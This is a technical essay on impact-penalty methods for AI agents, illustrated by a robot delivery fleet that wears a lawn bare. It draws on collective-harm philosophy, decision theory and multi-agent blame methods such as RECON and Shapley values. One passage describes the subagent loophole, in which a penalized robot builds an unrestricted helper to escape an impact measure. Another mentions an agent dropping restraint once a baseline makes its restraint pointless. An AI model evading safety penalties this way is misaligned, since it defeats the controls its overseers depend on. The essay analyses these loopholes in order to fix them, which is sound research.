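Impact measures handle repetition much better when a single long-lived agent does all of it. Suppose one robot is assigned all 200 trips, its state includes the number of crossings so far, and it can predict that the 100th will make the lawn bare. It uses attainable utility preservation with one auxiliary goal, keeping the lawn green. The first 99 crossings incur no penalty, because the robot could still achieve this goal by never crossing again. The 100th would make the goal impossible, raising the penalty from 0 to 1. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the robot stops at 99.

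How large $\lambda$ has to be depends on the baseline. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot once for ruining the lawn, and the robot can then cross the bare strip without further penalty. After 99 crossings, it has 101 trips left. If the shortcut saves two minutes per trip, as in the earlier example, it will save 202 minutes over those trips, so a robot that plans ahead will ruin the lawn unless $\lambda$ is equivalent to more than 202 minutes. The inaction baseline is stricter because it keeps penalizing the robot for as long as the strip is bare.

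Relative reachability can penalize even the first crossing. If the state distinguishes 101 levels of wear, from 0 to 100 crossings, each crossing makes one more level permanently unreachable and adds a penalty of $\lambda/101$. Over 100 crossings, these penalties add up to nearly the full value of the lawn. Every crossing up to the 100th adds the same penalty and saves the same two minutes, so the robot will take the shortcut either on all 200 trips or on none, rather than stopping at 99.

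The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the robot can return to the starting state, does worst. The first crossing would incur the maximum penalty because the robot can't undo it, so the other 199 crossings would add nothing.

A fleet could also stop at 99 if every robot had an up-to-date count of all the crossings and expected the others to stop. But if the robot about to make the 100th crossing treats the others' behavior as fixed and expects another to cross 72 minutes later anyway, it predicts that the lawn will soon be bare whether or not it crosses. The penalty for crossing then almost vanishes.

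### Wear that is missing from the state

Most robots don't have such a count. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri object that relative reachability and similar methods assume the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, which almost never happens outside games. A robot that doesn't record wear can't predict which crossing will leave the lawn bare, and no choice of baseline or deviation measure can make up for the missing information.

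Designers also leave details out on purpose. Armstrong and Levinstein sort continuous quantities into bins and ignore differences within a bin. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested making the description of the world as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. People care whether a lawn is green or bare, so a description with just those two values seems to satisfy the rule, but it stays the same through the first 99 crossings.

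The agent also has to learn what repetition does. In Turner and colleagues' main experiments, the agent learned the value of the auxiliary goals by trial and error, moving at random for the first 4,000 episodes. Schimpf and Fluri warn that methods with such a warm-up period can't guarantee safety until that period ends. A delivery robot that learned only this way would have to see a lawn go bare before it could avoid causing the same damage.

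### Resets and other robots in the baseline

In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, each episode lasts at most 20 steps, and then the world resets. If a designer treats each delivery as an episode, the simulation restores the lawn between trips, although the real lawn stays worn. The penalty for each delivery then covers at most one crossing's worth of wear, measured from the lawn's condition when that delivery began.

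Longer memory also creates difficulties. Krakovna said in the interview that after an agent has operated for years, a world in which it never acted is so different from the real one that comparing them hardly seems relevant. One possible remedy, which Krakovna called ad hoc, is to reset the inaction baseline whenever the agent completes a sub-task. If each delivery is a sub-task, the measure would then no longer count the wear from earlier deliveries.

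Researchers solved the sushi problem with an inaction baseline, which excludes from the penalty whatever would have happened without the agent. This removes a robot's incentive to interfere with someone's lunch. The baseline also includes the actions of the other 19 robots, because the formula does not distinguish a person eating sushi from another copy of the same policy crossing the same lawn.

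Schimpf and Fluri found a similar weakness in a later method by Krakovna and colleagues, which rewards an agent for keeping future tasks possible, but only those that would also have been possible under the baseline. They imagine a case where doing nothing would allow a second, destructive AI to appear and make nearly every task impossible. The first agent then has nothing to gain by preserving any task, so it returns to pursuing its original reward without restraint. They argued this from the algorithm and did not run experiments. In the lawn example, 19 ordinary delivery robots are enough to produce the same effect.

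Armstrong and Levinstein's formula can give a different answer because it compares probabilities given $X$ and $\neg X$ instead of measuring what one robot caused. If each robot has its own switch, $\neg X$ removes one robot and the lawn is still bare. If a single switch starts the whole fleet, $\neg X$ removes all 20, and the comparison is between 200 crossings and none. They mention in a footnote that designers might prefer to count only what the AI causes. For a fleet that starts together, that choice could determine whether the measure registers the damage.

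### A penalty weight tuned for one robot

The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Krakovna said that a range of values worked in the grid with the box, but that it was unclear whether this would hold in more complex environments.

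The lawn can produce such a jump. Suppose a delivery earns 20 points and loses one point per minute, so the paved route earns 14 points and the four-minute lawn route earns 16. Any delivery changes the world by 0.1, and crossing the lawn adds 1/101. As the designer lowers $\lambda$ from a high value, the robot makes its first delivery at about 145, by crossing the lawn. The paved route becomes worthwhile only when $\lambda$ falls to 140. The robot would prefer the pavement to the lawn only if $\lambda$ were above 202, but then it makes no deliveries.

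Even a weight that works for one robot may fail for many. With the logarithmic damage curve, a robot's penalty is 0.69 if it is alone on the lawn but 0.049 if it is one of 20. If a designer tested a single robot and found a $\lambda$ just high enough to keep it off the grass, the fleet would need a $\lambda$ 14 times as high. The right value would change again whenever the company bought more robots.

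The automatic adjustment in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does not solve this, because Overman and Bayati score the loss from each action separately. Suppose the fleet shares one weight, $\lambda$, with their settings of $\eta=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The first 99 crossings are harmless, so each lowers $\lambda$ by 0.015 until it reaches zero. The 100th destroys the lawn and raises $\lambda$ by 0.285, and the next 100 crossings, over bare ground, bring it back down. The fleet has caused one loss in 200 actions, a rate of 0.5%, which is a tenth of the 5% the designer was willing to tolerate.

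One of their own tests resembles the lawn example. An agent crosses a grid inhabited by eight species whose populations grow and shrink with the seasons, and the harm from each step is the number of organisms in the square it enters. Adjusting $\lambda$ earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 when it was fixed, at nearly the same rate of harm. But the formula for harm uses the number of organisms in the square at that moment and does not include how many times the agent has already visited it.

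Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. They show that it still works when losses are discovered late, as long as the delay has a limit and the system can match each loss to the action that caused it. The worn strip fails the matching condition, because nobody can match it to one of the 200 crossings. The penalty in *The Helpful Agent Problem* probably has the same gap, since it applies to favors that do harm, and a favor might be harmless once but harmful when repeated a hundred times.

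### Groups of AIs and subagents

Armstrong and Levinstein identify part of this problem, warning that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact through their individual decisions. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch and not a proof that no further problems remain.

If 20 delivery robots each cross a lawn ten times, their 200 crossings can wear out the grass, even though ten crossings do no damage. Making each robot indifferent to the others would not prevent this, because each would evaluate only its own ten crossings. Indifference may prevent AIs from deliberately building on one another's work, but the robots can wear out the grass without cooperating.

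The same paper uses this kind of indifference to produce a large effect on purpose. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each is designed to consider only the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so supplying the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs therefore supply their coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid. In the lawn example, too, one machine has no effect and all of them together have a large one, but nobody wants the result.

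A related loophole is for the agent to build another agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot that is penalized if it becomes better or worse at reaching a red button. The robot builds a helper and programs it to stand still for two turns, then do whatever serves the first robot's real goal. The first robot can still reach the button as fast as before, so it is not penalized for building the helper. It then does nothing, which is never penalized under the stepwise baseline, while the helper acts without restriction.

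The loophole exists because the penalty depends on what the first robot could do, not on what happens in the world. It mainly defeats measures meant to stop an agent from gaining power. Armstrong found that, with the inaction baseline, the loophole doesn't help an agent evade a penalty for losing abilities, so it undermines attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability. *Low impact agency* adds that a measure based on facts about the world, like Armstrong and Levinstein's long list, applies equally whether the agent or its helper causes the change.

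If the first robot had done nothing, its helper would not exist, so everything the helper does counts as a difference from the inaction baseline. This protection doesn't extend to a fleet, because the other 19 delivery robots would cross the lawn whether or not the first one acted. Their crossings cancel out of the comparison even if the measure tracks every fact about the grass.

Schimpf and Fluri list an extension to groups of different agents as future work. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, the paper with the shelf-moving robots, has since addressed part of this problem with a joint penalty for what the robots do together.

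## Who is responsible when no single act does harm

When 20 robots together ruin a lawn but no single robot makes a marginal difference, a penalty on marginal effects penalizes none of them. Moral philosophers have debated this problem for decades. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, defines collective harm cases as those in which things get worse if enough people act in a certain way, but no single act makes a difference. According to the "inefficacy argument", nobody in such a case has an outcome-based reason to refrain.

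The philosopher Julia Nefsky distinguishes two ways to answer this argument. One is to show that each act does make a difference, or at least might. The other is to accept that the act makes none and find another reason not to do it. Both answers concern people, so applying them to robots is an inference.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

The best-known example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

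It would be absurd if this reorganization made the torture acceptable. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. These are the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

In the earlier lawn example, 20 robots each cross the lawn ten times, and the grass goes bare at the 100th crossing. The lawn survives only if at least 11 robots stay away. Any 11 would do, which gives 167,960 possible groups, and each robot belongs to 55% of them. Parfit's principle therefore applies equally to all 20 robots.

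Parfit applies the principle to people, such as the torturers, who know that enough others will act the same way. A delivery robot with no record of the other robots' trips lacks this information, but the company that runs the fleet has it.

Parfit uses a rescue example to reject the seemingly simpler view that each of $n$ agents is responsible for $1/n$ of the harm. Four people standing on a platform can raise 100 trapped miners. You could join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own while a fifth person takes your place. If you count a quarter of the miners as yours, joining looks better, at 25 lives to ten. But if you go elsewhere, all 110 people live.

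Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects on principle to assigning people equal shares of the total. Such a share has no particular connection to what an individual act changed, so nobody can tell from it what would have happened if they had acted differently.

Another way to hold individuals responsible is to separate causing a harm from making a difference to it. Katz argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm that would have happened anyway. That seems right for the lawn, since every wheel that crossed it pressed on the grass. But Katz acknowledges the deeper problem of explaining why such a small contribution should count against the buyer.

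### Kagan's expected harm

Kagan takes the first of Nefsky's two routes. In one of Kagan's examples, thousands of factories release a toxin so high in the air that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory. Many people fall ill, but each owner can say a single molecule never made anyone sick. Kagan thinks such descriptions are mistaken, because the harm has to start somewhere.

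For example, suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order. A customer who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if each purchase made one chicken suffer.

The same reasoning applies to a lawn that loses a patch worth 100 at every 100th crossing. If a robot knows nothing about the total, the expected harm of one more crossing is

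$$\frac{1}{100}\times 100=1$$

A crossing is harmless for 99 out of 100 possible totals and very harmful for the other one. Its position in the sequence doesn't matter. If exactly 200 crossings take place, removing any one of them, whether the 12th or the 200th, leaves 199 and saves the second patch.

The calculation lets a designer assign an expected amount of damage to each crossing without identifying the critical one. Over many lawns with unpredictable numbers of crossings, these amounts add up to roughly the damage the robots do.

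### Objections from Nefsky and Budolfson

Some harms may build up without any single act making a noticeable difference. Kagan argues that even the torturers' victims must feel a difference at some turn. If someone asks a victim after each turn whether the pain is worse than at the start, the answer is "no" at first and "yes" by the end, so it has to change at some turn. Nefsky replied in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011) that a change in the answer need not reflect a change in the pain, because "worse" is vague. Similarly, a person watching a white wall darken very slowly will at some point stop calling it white, but the shades just before and after that point may look identical.

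For a lawn, this objection applies to some kinds of damage more than others. A crossing can kill a countable number of plants, so every crossing may make a physical difference. But if the harm is that the lawn looks shabby, it may be that no single crossing made it so.

Mark Budolfson's objection applies even when everyone agrees that the steps exist. *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019) describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could in theory trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but a customer who knows the sales figures can be almost certain that it won't. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore far below the average effect. Real supply chains often have slack of this kind.

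A fleet's total may be just as predictable. If $N$ is the number of crossings that everyone else makes, one more crossing destroys a patch only when $N$ is 99, 199, 299 and so on. Its expected cost is

$$100\times\big[P(N=99)+P(N=199)+P(N=299)+\dots\big]$$

Suppose a robot expects the others to make 150 crossings, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve. The result depends on how uncertain it is:

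| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that one more crossing destroys a patch | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 crossings | 0.98% | 0.98 |
| 20 crossings | 0.18% | 0.18 |
| 10 crossings | 0.00003% | 0.00003 |

With a standard deviation of 50, Kagan's answer of 1 is nearly right. With a standard deviation of 10, the crossings almost certainly destroy one patch, an average harm of 0.67 per crossing, but the expected harm of each crossing is almost zero. Kagan's answer can also be too low. If the robot expected 199 other crossings, with the same standard deviation of 10, the expected harm of a crossing would be 4.

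A delivery company keeps logs and can forecast its traffic, so it is probably in the bottom row. Better forecasts would make each crossing seem less harmful but would not save any grass.

In Kagan's defense, the low figure is correct for one additional crossing. If the total will be between 120 and 180, one crossing more or less does not matter. But a company deciding where its robots should drive is deciding about many crossings at once.

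### One decision for the whole fleet

A person who cuts across a lawn can't control what everyone else does, so it makes sense to treat the other crossings as fixed. The developer of a fleet controls every crossing the fleet makes. If all 200 trips follow the same policy, the developer chooses how many of them cross the lawn, from none to 200. The shortcut saves two minutes per trip, so sending all 200 across would save 400 minutes but ruin the lawn.

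Kagan begins with a story from the "good old days", in which a factory owner dumps poison into a stream and a village girl dies. Had the owner acted differently, she would have lived. We can condemn the dumping even if we judge acts only by the difference they make, and we can condemn the developer's choice for the same reason.

Each robot is like one of the thousand torturers in Parfit's example, who each press a button once. The developer controls every robot's acts, and so is like Parfit's earlier torturer, who turned one switch a thousand times. That torturer could hardly claim innocence on the grounds that each turn was imperceptible.

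The argument works only if the developer's own fleet makes a difference. Suppose three companies each send 70 robots across the lawn, making 210 crossings in total. Without any one company there would still be 140, enough to wear the lawn bare, so each company can say that its fleet changed nothing. Similarly, in another of Kagan's examples, each villager takes one extra fish from a lake, and the fish population crashes even though no single fish matters. Developers of language models may face this problem too, since models from different companies often give similar answers. A company that made its own model's answers more varied might change little if people could still get the usual answer everywhere else.

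Customers are also still in the original situation. A student who orders a burrito may send one more robot across the grass, but doesn't control the other orders. Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* begins with consumer choices like this, which may have serious effects together even though one purchase seems to make no difference. Whatever a customer's share of the blame, the developer can reroute every delivery with one software update, so it makes sense to go to the developer first.

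### Judging rules instead of acts

An older way to condemn acts that are harmless on their own is to ask "what if everyone did that?" Rule consequentialism is a more systematic version, which judges acts by whether they follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. Kagan declines to use either idea because a rule can condemn an act that has no bad results, which conflicts with the belief that an act's own results determine whether it is wrong.

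Another common objection is that such rules assume cooperation that may not happen. If everyone else walks on the grass, one person who stays on the pavement loses two minutes without saving the grass. This objection mostly doesn't apply to identical copies, because when a developer changes the rule, every copy follows the new one, and the predicted effects of universal compliance actually occur.

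But the rule needs careful wording. Asking "What if every robot crossed?" rules out all 200 crossings, although the lawn could have survived 99. A rule that let robots cross at random on 40% of their trips would lead to about 80 crossings and save about 160 minutes, with roughly a one in 400 chance of reaching 100 crossings. A developer should therefore compare several rules rather than only ask whether everyone may cross.

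Kagan also considers giving duties to groups. Polluters who have each done nothing wrong would then still have failed in a duty they hold together. It is hard to explain how the group's duty binds each member, because one polluter can't act for the group. But a fleet's developer can act for all its robots, so the developer is the obvious one to carry out a duty that belongs to the fleet.

### Copies that reason about one another

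The robots described so far only follow a policy. A more capable agent might ask what it should do, given that thousands of copies are asking the same question. Decision theorists disagree about the answer.

Suppose the 20 robots can reason in this way and all share one objective. They gain a point for every minute the fleet saves and lose 1,000 points if the lawn goes bare. A robot that crosses on all ten of its trips saves 20 minutes. The fleet's score is then:

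| The other 19 robots | This robot crosses | This robot stays off |
|---|---|---|
| All cross | −600 | −620 |
| All stay off | 20 | 0 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by what it causes. One robot's choice doesn't cause the others' choices, and crossing is 20 points better in both rows, so under this theory the robot should cross. If all 20 reason this way, the fleet scores −600. The robots aren't selfish, since they all want the same thing, but they still get a bad result.

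Other theories treat the copies' choices as linked. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares propose that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Identical robots in the same state must all cross or all stay off. The only possible scores are −600 if they cross and 0 if they stay off, so each robot should stay off.

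Evidential decision theory often reaches the same answer for a different reason. It recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. A robot's decision to stay off is evidence that its copies will too, and even quite weak evidence can be enough to favor staying off. Suppose the others will certainly cross if this robot does. Suppose also that if it stays off, there is a probability $q$ that they all stay off, and otherwise they all cross. Staying off then has an expected score of $-620(1-q)$, which is better than the −600 for crossing whenever $q$ is above about 3%.

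A causal decision theorist would object that this mistakes evidence about the other robots for influence over them. By the time one robot chooses, the others' programs are already in place. If the others are going to cross, this robot's detour adds 20 minutes and prevents no harm, however strong the evidence its choice provides about theirs. David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that two similar prisoners face the same kind of problem, and he held that the rational choice is to ignore the correlation.

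Defenders of linked choices reply that one robot can't detour while the others cross if they all run the same deterministic program in the same state. The causal theorist can accept this and still say that even a perfect correlation gives one robot no control over the others.

The dispute matters less for the developer, whose choice of program causes every copy's behavior. Under causal decision theory, too, the developer should compare −600 with 0 and keep the robots off the grass. The theories give different answers only for a copy that makes its own decision after deployment. Today's delivery robots probably don't reason about their copies, but a language model can.

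### What Claude's constitution says about scale

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, addresses this situation in *Claude's Constitution*, a document it uses in training. In the preface, as it appeared on its website in late November 2026, Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude. The passages below come from the version dated January 21, 2026.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different intentions send it messages. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask what response would be best for all of them. If the users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined, most are probably curious or worried about safety, so Claude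 can explain what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if they ask for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. Suppose 1,000 users ask the same question, and the answer gives 1 unit of benefit to each of 999 honest users but lets the other user do 5,000 units of harm. Answering benefits almost everyone who asks, but a policy of answering does 4,001 units more harm than good.

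The exercise mainly deals with differences among users, so it does not automatically count harm from giving everyone the same answer. If 1,000 people ask for a story idea and all receive the same plot, each may be pleased and none has bad intentions. Claude would also have to imagine the 1,000 finished stories side by side to notice the loss of variety.

Other passages come closer to describing harm from repetition. Askell and colleagues warn that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want it to avoid a "homogenization of views". They also think Claude should be cautious about acting independently because at its scale, errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations" and may be harder to correct. If Claude wrongly concludes from a pattern in a company's accounts that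 it should report a fraud, other copies that see the same pattern may make the same mistake.

Duplication can also be useful. Askell and colleagues want Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that people seizing power illegitimately have traditionally needed. A soldier who refuses an order may change nothing if others obey, but when refusing is part of a model's policy, all of its copies refuse at once.

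The document also lists the counterfactual impact of Claude's actions as a factor to weigh, for example whether the information is freely available. Weighing the impact of each action separately can conflict with thinking in policies. Giving a widely available answer to everyone who asks could still have a large effect, even if giving it one more time changes nothing.

Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic trains Claude and is "ultimately responsible" for it. Companies that build products on Claude accept Anthropic's usage policies and take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. This division also seems sensible for a fleet of delivery robots. The developer would be responsible for how the robots choose routes, and a university that drew the map would be responsible for marking the lawn as a road.

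### Charging the act, the policy or the developer

Charging can mean subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward, or making someone pay for the damage. Kagan's calculation supports penalizing each act when nobody can predict the total. Once a company can predict it, the expected harm from one crossing may be close to zero or several times the average, so the penalty should depend on the whole policy's effects. Rule consequentialism and the theories of linked choices also support evaluating the policy.

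Penalizing one copy's act can change the policy that all the copies share. If training makes one robot's program avoid the lawn, every copy of that program avoids it. But a penalty based on one robot's marginal effect may be far too small to change the program.

The developer should pay for most of the damage. Under Parfit's principle, each crossing can be wrong because of the damage the crossings do together, but a robot that doesn't know about the other crossings is hard to blame and can't pay for new turf. The developer set the policy and can change it. Even causal decision theory, which gives an individual copy the weakest reason to stay off the grass, supports holding the developer responsible when its fleet is large enough to ruin the lawn by itself.

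How much blame the developer deserves also depends on what it could have foreseen. A company whose robots wear out one lawn may have made an honest mistake, but it should then be able to tell from its logs when they are about to wear out a second. When several companies' fleets damage a lawn together, it may be that no single fleet made a difference, and working out what each company should pay would require counting the crossings of every fleet.

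## Penalties and rules that count the whole fleet

Harm can build up without anyone deciding to allow it. In *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), the economist Alfred Kahn described how Ithaca, New York, lost its passenger trains. The trains were the only reliable way to reach the city in bad weather, but in good weather people preferred to drive, fly or take a bus, so the railway no longer earned enough to keep the service going. Each traveler had chosen only how to make one trip, and nobody had asked them whether they would pay to keep the trains.

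The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). Almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared between 1950 and 1970. No one had planned this loss, which happened in small pieces through hundreds of separate decisions.

Unlike Ithaca's travelers, a fleet's developer can decide about all the trips at once, but needs a penalty or rule that covers their total effect. Computer scientists have begun to develop joint penalties, which score all the agents' behavior together, and environmental agencies have long reviewed combined effects.

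### How RECON divides a joint penalty

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, by Pulkit Rustagi and Sandhya Saisubramanian, deals with robots that do little or no harm alone, such as those that block a warehouse corridor only when several carry large shelves through it at once. The paper's method, RECON, has four steps:

1. Each robot computes an optimal policy for its own task and ignores side effects.
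2. A central monitor examines all the policies together and calculates a joint penalty for the harm.
3. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the system divides it among the robots according to how much harm each could have avoided.
4. The robots plan again, with their shares of the penalty as a second objective.

To find out what harm a robot could have avoided, the software changes only the features relevant to that harm. In the corridor, it compares the actual situation with one in which the robot carries a different shelf. It keeps the robot's location the same, because changing it would introduce differences unrelated to the size of the load.

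Let $R$ be the joint penalty, $R^*$ the largest possible joint penalty, and $R_i^{\min}$ the lowest penalty that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing its own load. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$'s share $B_i$ is

$$B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{2}\left(R^*+R-R_i^{\min}\right)$$

Suppose three robots are in the corridor, two carrying large shelves and one carrying a small shelf, and the penalty is $\ln(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of large shelves. The joint penalty is 1.10 and the maximum is 1.39. Either robot with a large shelf could have lowered the penalty by 0.41 by carrying a small one. The robot with the small shelf could only have raised it, by 0.29, by carrying a large one. The formula assigns 0.42 to each robot with a large shelf and 0.26 to the one with the small shelf.

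The third robot is therefore assigned nearly a quarter of the penalty, although it could not have done better. The cause is $R^*$, which Rustagi and Saisubramanian include to keep shares from becoming negative.

The same term would help with the 20 delivery robots that ruin a lawn while each has a marginal effect of zero. If the monitor scored all ten days of crossings together, no robot alone could have reduced the damage, so every $b_i$ would equal $R^*/2$. Each robot's penalty would be a twentieth of the damage, and the penalties would add up to the full damage. This follows from the formula, but the paper does not test such a case.

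When the robots plan again, each robot uses its share of the penalty only to choose among actions that are nearly as good for the task as the best one. The designer decides how much task reward a robot may give up, which is called slack. The paved route takes the delivery robots two minutes longer than the lawn, so with less than two minutes of slack they would keep crossing the grass, however large the penalty.

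The shares also apply only to the original policies. If all the robots switched from one corridor to another, they could block the second one instead. Repeating the four steps until the harm stopped would take a lot of computing, so Rustagi and Saisubramanian train a model on the calculated shares to predict the penalty in situations the robots have not yet encountered.

### Results with simulated and real robots

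Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings. Underwater robots carrying chemical samples could damage coral if several came near it at once. Kitchen robots made soup and had to keep the ingredients away from smelly garbage bins. Warehouse robots carrying large shelves could block narrow corridors.

In tests with 25 robots in each setting, the researchers changed the policies of between 10% and 100% of the robots, starting with those most to blame. RECON could reduce harm without changing most of the policies, so the researchers changed half of them in tests with other numbers of robots. RECON consistently left less harm than two older methods. For 100 robots, computation took an average of 4 minutes in the coral setting and 12 minutes in the warehouse, but nearly three and a half hours in the kitchen.

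The lawn survives only if at least 11 of the 20 delivery robots stay off it, so changing the policies of half of them would not be enough.

In a physical test, two small wheeled robots made deliveries on an indoor course with areas that the researchers had designated as harmful. The layout made some harm unavoidable. The rate of encounters with harmful states was 40.33% under the original policies and 10.33% under the version of RECON that predicts penalties for new situations. A penalty based on each robot's marginal effect lowered the rate only to 38.86%. Another method, which makes each robot take the others into account, raised it to 46.83% because it reduced the penalties, which made the robots less cautious. The harm existed only on the map and the fleet had only two robots, so the test is better evidence that the software can run on real machines than that it would protect a real reef.

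RECON also needs a model of the harm, which a designer has to supply or learn from people's feedback. In the simulations, the penalty rose with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, on the assumption that an eleventh robot makes little difference to a corridor that ten already block. The results might differ for harm that accelerates or has a threshold.

The penalty depends only on the present state, which is its main limitation for lawns and roads. Ten robots that crowd into a corridor together incur a large penalty, but ten that pass through one at a time incur little or none, however often they return. A designer could add accumulated wear to the state, but then each robot's trips would change the conditions that the other robots face, and RECON's planning method assumes that this does not happen.

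### Marginal effects, equal shares and Shapley values

Credit assignment methods divide a team's result among its members. The simplest is the difference reward, the team's result minus what it would have been without a given agent. Applied to harm, it measures the agent's marginal effect. It is quick to calculate, but it is zero for every robot on the ruined lawn.

The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's marginal effect over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose the 20 robots join one at a time, and each adds ten crossings. Whichever robot joins tenth brings the total to 100 and ruins the lawn. Each robot is tenth in one twentieth of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.05, and the 20 values add up to 1, the loss of the whole lawn.

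Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that Shapley values take too much computation for groups of a few hundred agents. Even 100 different robots form about 10^30 possible subgroups. But identical robots that make the same trips all have the same Shapley value, so a fleet's developer can calculate it by dividing the total damage by the number of robots.

Shapley values can also divide responsibility when several companies share a lawn. Suppose three companies make 90, 60 and 60 crossings, and the lawn goes bare at 100. No company can ruin the lawn alone, but any two can, so whichever company joins second does the damage. Each is equally likely to be second, so each is assigned a third of the responsibility, although one made 43% of the crossings. A university seeking compensation might find it fairer to charge by the crossing.

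Equal shares can also change what the robots do. On the logarithmic damage curve used earlier, an equal share for each of 20 robots is 0.152, about three times the marginal penalty of 0.049. If crossing is worth 0.1 to each robot and the penalty is subtracted from its reward, the equal share stops them all from crossing, which is better for the fleet.

When each additional robot does more damage than the last, an equal share of the total is too low a penalty. Suppose $N$ robots do $N^2$ units of damage and crossing is worth 30 to each. In a fleet of 29, each robot's share is 29, which is less than 30, so all of them cross. Together they gain 870 and do 841 units of damage, for a net benefit of 29, compared with 225 if 15 crossed.

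Charging each robot an equal share also works only if the robots respond together. If only one of the 20 robots stays off the lawn to avoid its 0.05 charge, the lawn still goes bare. Copies of one policy respond together, but robots from different companies may not.

### Coordination among neighbors

RECON needs a central program with access to every robot's policy. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) proposes that robots coordinate with their neighbors instead. The method splits the joint penalty into parts, one for each small group of robots that can do harm together. One member of each group stores what the group has learned, and the robots exchange messages to choose a good combination of actions. They do not have to reveal how their own tasks work, which could help if they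 belong to different companies.

In one simulation, four to seven robots pushed boxes across floors that made a loud noise when neighboring robots pushed at the same time. With seven robots, coordination reduced side effects by 90%, the best result in the study. The robots used an average of 36% of their slack, compared with less than 3% with six robots. Choudhury and colleagues also tried dividing each group's penalty equally among robots that did not communicate. This reduced side effects less than coordination did and used more slack on average at every group size.

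The robots learn what counts as harm from a person who approves or disapproves of their joint actions, and software extends these judgments to new situations. This would work poorly for the lawn, because a person who looked at a single crossing would probably approve it, and approving 200 crossings one at a time would teach the robots that all 200 were harmless. Choudhury and colleagues assume that side effects follow immediately from what the robots do together in one state, which excludes gradual wear.

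### Farm planners that count passes

Agricultural engineers have gone further in including wear in the objective. Santos, Ferraz and colleagues (2018), in *Path planning aware of soil compaction for steep slope vineyards*, warned that robots can make soil compaction worse because they can repeat the same trajectories. According to Montagnon and colleagues, early planners used fixed maps of soil vulnerability. Faizullin, Imamov and colleagues, in *Agricultural Field Coverage with a Group of Mobile Robots*, plan for a whole group of robots using a grid map of compaction risk, and also limit the robots' energy use.

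Another approach is to multiply a vehicle's weight by the distance it drives. The thesis *Route Optimization of Primary and Service Units In Agricultural Harvesting Operations* reduced this total by up to 10.45% in tests on three fields. Its planner also accounts for wet spots. But weight times distance is the same for ten passes over one strip as for one pass over each of ten strips, so by itself it treats damage as proportional to the number of passes.

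*Fields2Cover* (Mier, 2026) presents a planner called Soil2Cover that distinguishes first passes from later ones. A farm robot has to drive along every crop row, but the planner can choose the order of the rows and the route between them. The robot travels between rows on the headlands, the strips at the edge of the field where machines turn.

Soil2Cover scores each stretch of a route as

$$f(n)=L\cdot B(n)$$

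where $L$ is its length and $B(n)$ is the increase in soil density after $n$ passes. $B$ comes from an established model of soil, in which density rises quickly at first and then levels off. The planner first finds a route as if no ground had been used. It then counts how often that route uses each stretch, recalculates what one more pass would cost there, and plans again. It stops when the same route comes out twice in a row.

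For example, suppose the first pass adds 0.20 to the soil's density and the second adds 0.06. Driving 100 meters over fresh soil then does 20 units of damage, while driving the same distance over a track the robot has already used once does 6. A route of up to 333 meters along the old track would do less damage than a direct 100-meter route over fresh soil.

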